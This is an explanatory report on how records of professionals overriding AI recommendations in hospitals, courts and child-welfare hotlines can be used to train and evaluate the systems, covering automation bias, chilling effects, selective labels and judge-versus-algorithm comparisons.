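# Learning from Expert Overrides of AI Recommendations Without Discouraging Them

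## What an override is and what gets recorded

Hospitals, courts, banks and airlines use software that proposes decisions to trained professionals, who choose whether to accept them. Each proposal is a recommendation, whether it is a suggested prescription, an alert or a risk score with a default action attached. An override is a professional's decision to reject or change a recommendation. An override record is the stored data on one recommendation and the response to it, including who responded and any reason given. Developers want these records because they come from people who are trained to notice errors and are dealing with the real case. But an employer or a court can use the same record as evidence about the professional, and professionals who know this may act differently.

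In an invented case, a patient arrives at a hospital with pneumonia, and the prescribing software recommends amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The patient remembers getting a rash from penicillin as a child, but the chart doesn't mention it. The doctor dismisses the recommendation and orders doxycycline, an unrelated antibiotic. If the patient really is allergic, this was a correct override, meaning an override of a recommendation that was wrong. But many people who report a penicillin allergy turn out on testing not to have one. If this patient doesn't, amoxicillin may well have been the better drug, and the doctor made a mistaken override, meaning an override of a recommendation that was right. (Right and wrong refer to the patient's actual condition. The doctor may have acted sensibly on what was known at the time.) If the doctor had accepted amoxicillin for a patient who really was allergic,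 that would have been a missed error. The log entry for the switch to doxycycline looks the same whether or not the allergy was real.

### Accepting, modifying, rejecting and ignoring

The doctor could also have kept amoxicillin and changed the dose. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train clinical AI on overrides and distinguishes three responses to a recommendation. A clinician can accept it and carry it out unchanged, modify it by doing something different but related, or reject it and take another action, which may be unrelated. Modifying and rejecting both count as overrides, but the difference matters to a developer because a changed dose suggests that the recommendation was nearly right.

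Ignored recommendations are difficult to record. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the main standards body for health data, lets a hospital's record system request advice from an outside service and display it as a "card". The user can accept a suggestion on the card, dismiss the card with or without a reason, or ignore it. The record system can report a dismissal to the service as an override, but it reports nothing about an ignored card, partly because the user might still act on it later.

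An ignored recommendation is not an override, because nobody has decided anything. Its effect on the patient depends on the software's default. If the software places the order unless somebody stops it, the order goes ahead, but if nothing happens without a click, ignoring the recommendation has much the same effect as rejecting it.

Real responses don't always fit neatly into these categories. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sivaraman and colleagues of how intensive-care clinicians responded to AI recommendations on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it, some considered it, and some negotiated with it, which Singh and colleagues consider the same as modifying it.

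### Automation bias

"Accepted" may mean that a doctor checked the chart and agreed with the software, or only that the doctor clicked. Accepting without checking is automation bias, which psychologists described in aviation long before hospitals had AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors leave no override record because there was no recommendation to respond to.

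The effect can be large. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped but still left a large drop. The AI was simulated, and a deployed tool would hopefully be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures probably don't carry over to ordinary practice.

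A more accurate system may not help either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation makes people check less, so clinicians are even less able to notice when it fails. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, calls the related habit of monitoring reliable systems poorly "automation complacency".

All this makes acceptances hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues imagine one clinician who accepts a heart-failure drug after confirming that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in range, and another who accepts it because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Both appear in the log as acceptances, but only the first provides much evidence about whether the drug was a good idea.

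### The fields of the record

A complete override record would have seven fields. The table shows them for the pneumonia case and compares them with two existing specifications: the minimum that US certification rules set for health-record software as of 2025, and the message that a record system sends to an outside service under CDS Hooks.

| Field | Pneumonia case | US certification minimum (2025) | CDS Hooks message |
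|---|---|---|---|
| Case information | Age, symptoms, chart | Date and location only | None, though the service received some when it gave its advice |
| Recommendation | Amoxicillin | Yes | Identifier of the card |
| Response | Rejected | Under "action taken" | "Accepted" or "overridden" |
| Action taken | Doxycycline | Yes | Only which suggestions the user accepted |
| Expert's identity | The doctor's name or number | Yes | Not in the message |
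| Reason | Remembered rash | If the user gives feedback | Optional code or comment |
| Later outcome | Recovery, or a return to hospital | No | No |

The certification minimum comes from *Decision support interventions* (2025) by ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software. It also requires the software to make the data available for export to a limited set of identified users. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), the feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" decision support, which ONC separates from predictive tools such as sepsis scores.

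This minimum is lopsided for learning from overrides. It requires the doctor's identity but not the patient's outcome, and it requires a reason only if the doctor chose to give one.

The CDS Hooks override message has no field for what the clinician did instead. The service would have a record of the doctor turning down amoxicillin, but not of the doxycycline, unless the doctor typed it into the comment box or the hospital supplied its own order data. Leaving out the clinician's name offers less privacy than it seems to, because the service can use the card's identifier to match the message to the original request to the service, which normally includes a user identifier.

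Singh and colleagues want a much fuller record. It would include the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, the action, the clinician, the clinician's payment contract, and a later outcome such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90 days. It has no field for the reason for the override. They would infer the reason from patterns across many overrides because, they say, clinicians do not label their overrides by type.

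Hospitals increasingly decide for themselves how much of this to keep. In October 2026 the US government finalized ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule that cuts back the certification program. From December 28 it removes the duty to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as what data the tool learned from, and the developer's duty to manage the tool's risks. In response, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) urges hospitals to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took.

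### Training the system and evaluating it

An override immediately changes which drug the patient gets. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides a single output. It distinguishes this from systemic oversight, in which someone looks across many cases and then recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. The people who do systemic oversight learn what happened at the bedside from the override record.

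Override records have two uses, training and evaluation. In training, developers adjust the system to bring its future recommendations closer to experts' choices. They use preference learning, a family of methods also used to train chatbots on human ratings. This works best when the record includes the expert's alternative, because "doxycycline rather than amoxicillin" is more informative than "not amoxicillin". In evaluation, people count or review overrides to judge whether the system is good enough to keep. A count is easy to get, but to interpret it, they need to know whether the expert or the system was right.

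Hospitals have mostly used overrides for evaluation. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They complain that researchers treat these figures only as a measure of failure, when each override could be a training example. Their enthusiasm deserves some skepticism because they work for a company, Altitude, and have not yet published tests of their method's predictions.

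Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is piloting AI in prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. If a non-approval counts as a recommendation to refuse, that is a very high override rate (the share of recommendations that experts override). It suggests that something is wrong with the AI, though it doesn't show which reversals were correct.

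Training and evaluating the system can also lead to evaluating the expert. Singh and colleagues' method estimates a capability score between 0 and 1 for every clinician in every clinical field, so that the model learns less from low scorers' overrides. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that a record kept purely to improve the software also produces a grade for each clinician. The paper mentions analysis for supervisors as one use of a more detailed version of that score.

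### Two questions, and the override threshold

The value of override records depends on whether they show where the AI is wrong and whether keeping them changes what experts do. If recording overrides leads experts to hold back their doubts, the records will make the AI look better than it is.

The second question needs a more exact form. The override threshold is how sure an expert must be that a recommendation is wrong before overriding it. Suppose the expert puts the probability that it is wrong at $p$. Let $M$ be the harm from a missed error and $W$ the harm from a mistaken override, and assume for simplicity that overriding a wrong recommendation always puts things right. Accepting then has an expected harm of $pM$ and overriding has an expected harm of $(1-p)W$. An expert who cares only about the patient overrides when

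$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If a missed error does four times as much harm as a mistaken override, the threshold is 20%. Now suppose that overriding also costs the expert something personally that accepting does not, such as a reason to type out, a question from a supervisor or a worry about how the entry would look in a lawsuit. Call this cost $k$, measured in the same units. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{W+k}{W+M},$$

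and if $k$ is as large as $W$, it doubles to 40%. A chilling effect is a rise in the override threshold caused by the recording or expected use of overrides.

A doctor who is 30% sure that a recommendation is wrong overrides it before the threshold rises and accepts it afterwards. If the doctor's confidence is well calibrated, three out of ten such recommendations are wrong. Accepting all ten does 12 units of harm (three missed errors at four units each), while overriding all ten does 7 (seven mistaken overrides at one unit each). So the chilling effect hurts patients here, even though most of the overrides it prevents would have been mistaken. But some experts override too readily to begin with, and a somewhat higher threshold would improve their decisions.

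### A numerical example

This report reuses one example with invented numbers. A system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. Experts override 600 of the wrong ones and 450 of the right ones.

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 600 correct overrides | 450 mistaken overrides | 1,050 |
| Accepted | 400 missed errors | 8,550 | 8,950 |
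| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The override rate in this example is 10.5%, far below the rates for medication alerts. The experts are fairly good. They catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and override only 5% of the right ones. But only 57% of their overrides are correct, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a 5% error rate produces many mistaken overrides. The example leaves out ignored recommendations and treats every recommendation as simply right or wrong, though real ones often aren't.

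The hospital's log contains only the totals in the last column, 1,050 overrides and 8,950 acceptances. It doesn't record how many of each were right or wrong, so someone has to find that out by other means.

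## What a recorded override says about the recommendation

An override is evidence that a recommendation was wrong, and its strength depends on how much more likely experts are to override wrong recommendations than right ones. In the numerical example, they were twelve times as likely to do so (60% against 5%). Before an override, the odds that a recommendation was wrong were 1 to 9. An override multiplies those odds by twelve, making them 12 to 9, or the 57% probability in the example. If experts had overridden right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, a developer would learn nothing from an override about whether the recommendation was wrong.

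Bayes' rule also puts a ceiling on how much one override can show:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{overridden}) = \frac{P(\text{overridden}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{overridden})} \le \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{overridden})}.$$

Doctors in some hospitals override 95% of medication alerts. If 60% of all alerts in such a hospital are wrong, then at most 63% of the overridden alerts are wrong. Developers there could learn more from the few alerts that doctors accept than from the overrides.

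### Five reasons for the same log entry

A developer who knows that an override was correct still has to work out what to fix. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by cause. Most of their examples involve SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure.

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions not taking their medication, and the chart doesn't show it | The information the system receives about patients |
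| Judgment | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The model's ranking of treatments |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing, and developers should leave the case out of the training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off on the treatment | The information the system receives about local rules |
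| Capability | A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to cardiology | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the help on offer |

Only judgment overrides should directly change which treatment the model prefers. The remembered rash in the pneumonia case is a context override. If developers entered it as a plain preference for doxycycline over amoxicillin, the model would start recommending doxycycline to everyone with a similar chart, even though most of those patients remember no such rash. It would be better to add the reported allergy to the chart.

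A judgment override can also be mistaken, and Singh and colleagues' example is debatable. A potassium level of 5.6 is high, but SGLT2 inhibitors don't usually raise potassium and seem to make dangerously high levels less likely. Another specialist might well have prescribed the drug.

The types are also hard to tell apart in a log. A referral to cardiology could reflect a clinic's protocol, a nurse practitioner's lack of confidence or a payment system that rewards referrals. Singh and colleagues would estimate a probability for each type from what the clinician did instead, their past overrides and how their colleagues responded to similar recommendations. They developed the types while working on a single deployment, and they concede that the categories may overlap elsewhere.

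Some overrides don't fit any of the five. *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (2025) describes an asthma nurse who overrode a recommendation to look for other causes of a patient's symptoms. The software had used the patient's breath test, but the recommendation looked like generic advice, and the nurse assumed that the software had ignored the test. This override came from a misunderstanding, and the fix would be to explain the recommendation better.

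### How often doctors are right to override medication alerts

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, and most alert systems follow fixed rules that people wrote. For example, a warning appears when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. These rule-based systems don't learn from data, so the results are only a rough guide to how experts respond to trained models.

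*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%, the same range that Singh and colleagues cite. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It depended heavily on the type of alert, and studies disagreed even about the same type. The share was 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The drug-interaction range is so wide that it is nearly useless as a guide to any particular hospital.

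Override rates vary widely even within Saudi Arabia. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors overrode 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on the type of visit. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported a rate of 92.2% for interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.2 million overrides in two and a half years at two hospitals in Riyadh, a rate of 95.2%. Doctors' judgment probably doesn't vary this widely, so much of the difference must come from which alerts each hospital displays. In Riyadh, 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin there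 had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several of these warnings.

An appropriate override is not the same as a correct one. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides. They found that in 246 cases the alert had followed its rule properly, and that in 244 cases the doctor had been right to override. At least 183 cases, or 60%, must therefore have been both. In those cases the software did what its designers intended and the doctor was still right to go ahead. Whether the recommendation was wrong depends on whether the alert meant "do not prescribe this" or "be careful". (The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most types of alert, so their figures don't describe the 4.2 million overrides as a whole.)

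In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied a better-maintained system, used by primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospital group had refined the system's roughly 5,000 drug-interaction rules to reduce false alarms, but prescribers still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. Many of the 158 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

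That is about a third of the overrides, but the figure applies to heavy overriders rather than prescribers in general. The researchers identified the 158 mainly by the patient's drug combination, and did their detailed chart review on the other 338. The 158 could therefore include overrides by doctors who had a good reason to combine two risky drugs for a particular patient.

Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate seem to be more dangerous to patients. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, patients had 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm.

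There is less evidence about trained models. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images of eardrums, then diagnose them again three months later with an AI's answer shown. Two experienced specialists had already agreed on the right answer for each image, and the AI got 95 of the 100 main diagnoses right. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

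Most of these overrides were mistaken, even those made by professors. One reason is that the AI was rarely wrong, so there were few correct overrides to make. Another is that the clinicians saw only the still image the AI had seen. They had no patient to question, so they couldn't make context overrides. In a clinic, their overrides might have been right more often.

### What doctors enter as a reason

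Singh and colleagues would also use doctors' stated reasons, where the software collects them, as a "direct if noisy label" of the type of override. But these labels can be mostly noise. In 37.7% of the Riyadh overrides, the doctor picked "no overridden reason selected" from the menu. In another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override happened. Doctors could also type a reason, but did so in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and Alsaidan and colleagues classed 68% of those entries as meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

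A sensible-looking reason may not be reliable either. In the Harvard practices, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", meaning the doctor would prescribe the drugs and order the tests needed to catch a problem. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the doctor had done the monitoring in only 43. Some of the others may have meant to do it and forgotten, while others may have clicked any reason that would close the window. Either way, using the stated reason to train a model would mean treating all these patients as monitored when most were not.

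Other logged overrides postpone a decision without rejecting or changing the recommended treatment. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and the log shows 742 overrides. In 650 of those, the doctor's reason was a plan to repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Doctors chose a separate option, "remind me next visit", another 182 times.

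The alert's timing explains much of this. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to respond before continuing. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet." In the trial that tested the alert, doctors who received it ordered the recommended care more often than doctors who did not (49.9% versus 34.6%). They placed some of those orders outside the alert, so some patients whose doctors overrode it probably got the recommended treatment anyway. Acceptances were also unreliable, since doctors who accepted the suggested orders signed only about a third of them.

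Reasons are also hard to collect in newer systems. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025), a trial of a language model built into health records, users rated only 47 of 815 responses, and 21 of those ratings included none of the reasons on the menu. Rating a response is different from overriding a recommendation, but most responses went unrated even though a rating takes about as little effort as an override.

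When doctors do explain their overrides, though, the comments can be very useful. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read override comments at a Boston hospital group with 282 active alert rules. Of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken and 13 needed improvement. One rule kept recommending beta blockers, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed it in a separate class. Doctors responded with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Another rule asked for blood tests in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

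Angry wording in doctors' comments predicted whether a rule had a fault, but how often they commented did not. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of angry comments, 16 had a fault, compared with about 12 of 20 rules picked at random. The researchers counted a rule as faulty if they found even one alert that contradicted its stated logic, so some of the faults may have been rare.

Comments can also help to separate the types of override. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy et al., 2024) gives three comments on a flu-vaccine alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center: "defer to primary team", "patient declined" and "out of season". Only "out of season" points to a fault in the rule. Vanderbilt's staff wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, which is a lot to read by hand. But experts found GPT-4's summaries of them more complete than those by two physicians, and models have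 improved a great deal since. Getting doctors to write comments is therefore now a bigger obstacle than reading them.

Overrides can also surge when the rule hasn't changed. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) investigated a Mayo Clinic alert that appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but the technical team found no error in the alert's logic. The researchers identified the end of the hospital's universal mask requirement around that time as one of the causes. A developer with only the log might have concluded that the software was broken.

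### The Allegheny score fault

Doctors see medication alerts so often that dismissing them can become a habit. Experts might treat a statistical prediction about a serious case differently. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that used its records on the family to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the software labeled the report a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

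The county later discovered that a software fault had made live database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the originals. Most were the same or close, but some differed a lot.

The fault accidentally created a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers could not ethically set up because they would have to deliberately show staff false scores about real children. Two reports could reach staff with the same displayed score even though the model would have scored one of them much higher with the right data. If staff had just followed the display, they would have investigated both kinds of report equally often.

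Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families in that band. This suggests that staff were right to be more concerned about the families whose score was too low. However, the county saw this outcome only for families it investigated, much as a court learns how defendants behave on bail only if it releases them.

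Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, and 43% of the wrong ones, by not investigating the report. The ratio between those rates is about 1.3. (Comparing wrong labels with correct ones would give a somewhat higher ratio, because the 34% includes wrong labels.) The equivalent ratio in the numerical example was twelve. So an override of a mandatory label was evidence of an error in the score, but probably weak evidence.

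The study can't show that staff noticed the errors. The fault systematically removed parts of a family's recorded history, but staff could still read the correct history in the county's data system. They may have reacted to what they read there without suspecting the score was wrong. They had also made these decisions before the model was introduced, and staff who had only ever worked with scores might have done worse. But they weren't ignoring the model altogether. Of the reports that qualified as mandatory on the corrected data, they investigated 58% before the model was introduced and 71% afterwards.

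The corrected score is still only the model's prediction from the right inputs, so it can be wrong too. The study therefore shows that experts can partly make up for information a model is missing, but not that they can tell when a model with complete information has misjudged a family, which is harder. The hotline staff had information that the faulty scores left out, whereas the ear clinicians had only the image the AI had seen, and most of their overrides were mistaken.

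## Which cases and outcomes reach the record

An AI system's error appears in the data as a confirmed correct override only if the system makes a recommendation, the expert examines it, notices the problem and acts, and an outcome then shows that the expert was right. The last condition limited the data in Allegheny County, which could see how a family fared mainly if staff had investigated it.

Suppose that the system in the numerical example should have made a recommendation in 200 further cases but made none. Added to its 1,000 wrong recommendations, that makes 1,200 errors. With invented numbers for the steps in between, they might thin out like this:

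| Filter | What it removes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a recommendation | 200 cases in which it should have made one | 1,000 |
| The expert examines it | 200 recommendations that the expert accepts unread | 800 |
| The expert notices a problem | 100 that look right on inspection | 700 |
| The expert acts | 100 that the expert doubts but accepts | 600 |
| An outcome shows who was right | 300 overrides with no telling outcome | 300 |

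If a patient's sepsis score never reaches the alarm level, the doctor has no alert to override, however sick the patient is. The number of cases left out this way depends on where the hospital sets that level. If the hospital raises it to reduce false alarms, the log will contain fewer overrides, and doctors will also miss some useful warnings. A retrained model can also stop making recommendations that experts used to override.

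Automation bias affects the second filter, which is whether the expert examines the recommendation. An expert who trusts the system too much may accept a wrong recommendation without checking it, so no override is recorded. But an override doesn't prove that anyone examined the recommendation, because a doctor who dismisses every pop-up unread still produces overrides, and some of them will be correct by luck.

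Whether an expert who checks a recommendation notices a problem depends on what the expert knows and can see. Experts are especially likely to miss errors they would have made themselves. This is a concern for models trained on the past decisions of the same profession, since they may have learned its habitual mistakes.

The fourth filter is the override threshold. An expert whose doubts fall below it accepts the recommendation, and the log records this the same way as acceptance by an expert with no doubts. Anything that raises the threshold keeps more errors out of the record. An approaching election may raise it for judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election follow recommendations to detain more often just before the vote.

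Outcomes can go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a patient moving to another hospital, but the problem is harder when the override itself is why they are missing.

### Errors among overrides and acceptances

In the numerical example, 600 of the 1,050 overrides (57%) correctly rejected a wrong recommendation. Experts accepted the other 400 wrong recommendations, which make up 4.5% of the 8,950 acceptances. Because the system's errors are much more common among overrides, someone looking for them would naturally study the overrides and ignore the acceptances.

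A dataset of overrides contains none of the 400 errors that experts accepted, and collecting ten times as many overrides wouldn't add any missed errors to it. A developer who checked every override and treated the correct ones as the full list of the system's errors would estimate its error rate at 6% when it is really 10%.

The overrides also overrepresent errors that are easy to spot. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations are glaring, like a dose ten times too high, and experts catch 90% of them. The other 400 are subtle, and experts catch 15%. The overrides then contain 540 glaring errors and 60 subtle ones, a ratio of nine to one, when the true ratio is three to two. Of the 400 errors that experts miss, 340 are subtle. A developer who works through the overrides will spend most of the time fixing the kind of errors that experts already usually catch.

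### Selective labels

When an expert overrides an AI recommendation, the outcome often can't show which of them was right. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcome data exist only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. Bail is the standard example. The court finds out whether a defendant released before trial misses a court date or is arrested again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

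Whether an outcome can be used to check a decision depends on what the judge decided, not on whether the decision was an override. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining (a lenient override), later events can count against the judge's decision. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing (a harsh override), nothing that happens later can show whether the override was correct. Both kinds are common. In the large US city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Since the algorithm recommended release for about five defendants in six, more than half of the overrides were harsh and cannot be checked against an outcome.

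Selective labels cause problems in training as well as evaluation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something different from what its developers intended. For example, they want to predict whether any defendant would misbehave if released, but the model estimates this only for defendants whom a judge considered safe enough to release.

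*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive in decisions that screen people in or out. A bank, for instance, doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Medicine usually has a milder version of this problem. The hospital in the pneumonia case can see how the patient does on doxycycline, but not how the same patient would have done on amoxicillin. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in long-term care because the software can follow patients after both accepted and overridden recommendations. That helps, but the outcomes are still only for the treatment each patient received.

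### Inverse-probability weighting

The simplest correction gives more weight to the kinds of cases whose outcomes are seldom observed. If a judge releases one in five defendants of some kind, each released defendant of that kind counts as five. In general, the weight is $1/e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the probability of observing the outcome for a case with recorded features $x$.

Here is an invented example with 200 defendants, in which the only recorded feature is whether a defendant has earlier arrests.

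| | Defendants | Released | Misconduct among released | Weight | Weighted misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier arrests | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Earlier arrests | 100 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 16 | | 50 |

Among released defendants, the misconduct rate is 16%. After weighting, the estimated rate for all 200 defendants is 25%, or 50 defendants. The raw rate was too low because judges had mostly released the safer group.

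Weighting the observed outcomes relies on two assumptions. The first is that every kind of defendant has some chance of release, because no weight can make up for a group with no outcomes. The 2018 paper on expert consistency gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. The second is that among defendants who look alike in the record, the judge's choice is unrelated to their actual risk.

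The second assumption usually fails. Suppose some defendants with earlier arrests have a sister in the courtroom who promises to drive them to every hearing, and the data don't include sisters. The judge releases the 20 safest of the 100. Eight of them misbehave, as before. But the 80 in jail are riskier than those 20, and 52 of them would have misbehaved, not the 32 that weighting assumes. The true rate for all 200 defendants is 70 out of 200, or 35%, but weighting still gives 25%. The recorded data are identical in both versions of the example, so a developer can't use them to test which version is true, even with a larger sample.

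*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) likewise finds selective labels hardest to deal with when factors that affect the outcome, including ones the model can't observe, also shaped past decisions. This is close to normal for override records, because every context override rests on information the system lacks. Weighting therefore fails for context overrides, which are some of the most useful to learn from.

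Another approach uses agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that assigns a negative outcome to a case if several decision-makers would tend to reject it. This is reasonable when the experts agree for good reasons, but if they share a prejudice, their biased judgments are recorded as if they were observed outcomes.

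### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues get around the problem by relying on different judges seeing similar defendants. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so the assignment of judges was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place.

They compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would look more skilled than a lenient one just for releasing fewer people. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers ask what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge's result is

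$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate that the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. A judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does gets a difference of zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers intended. A positive difference means that the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made things worse.

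The court's records give $M_j$ but not $M_{s(j)}$, because judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants. If one judge had released everybody with a score below the cutoff, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group, and the same rate would apply to the other judges' defendants because cases are assigned almost at random. If no judge did so, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate within the group against the judge's release rate, draw a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They repeat this for a series of cutoffs.

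Without the extra information from judge assignment, the researchers could only assume that all the detained defendants would have behaved, or that none would have. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0% to 98%.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group may still have made many correct overrides.

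The method assumes that the line continues straight up to 100%, or at least follows some reasonable curve, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The second assumption is more plausible here than in most courts because the law in this city allows bail judges no other aim. The main result also holds up well across a set of alternative estimates in an earlier version of the paper (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), where the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm stays between 87% and 98%.

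A more startling claim, that 69% of judges do worse than they would by releasing people at random, is much less certain. It has a standard error of 14 points, and the same alternative estimates range from 41% to 92%. Counting only release without money bail lowered the figure to 8%, although nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm. Many of the apparent mistakes may therefore have come from misjudging who could afford bail. The claim also depends on the small gap between the 15.9% misconduct rate among released defendants and the estimated rate if the city had released everyone, which is 14.7% with a standard error of 1 point.

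The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers counted a judge as skilled unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm, and compared the two groups. This generous definition probably puts some less skilled judges in the skilled group, which makes the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

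The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The groups also had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted skill, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

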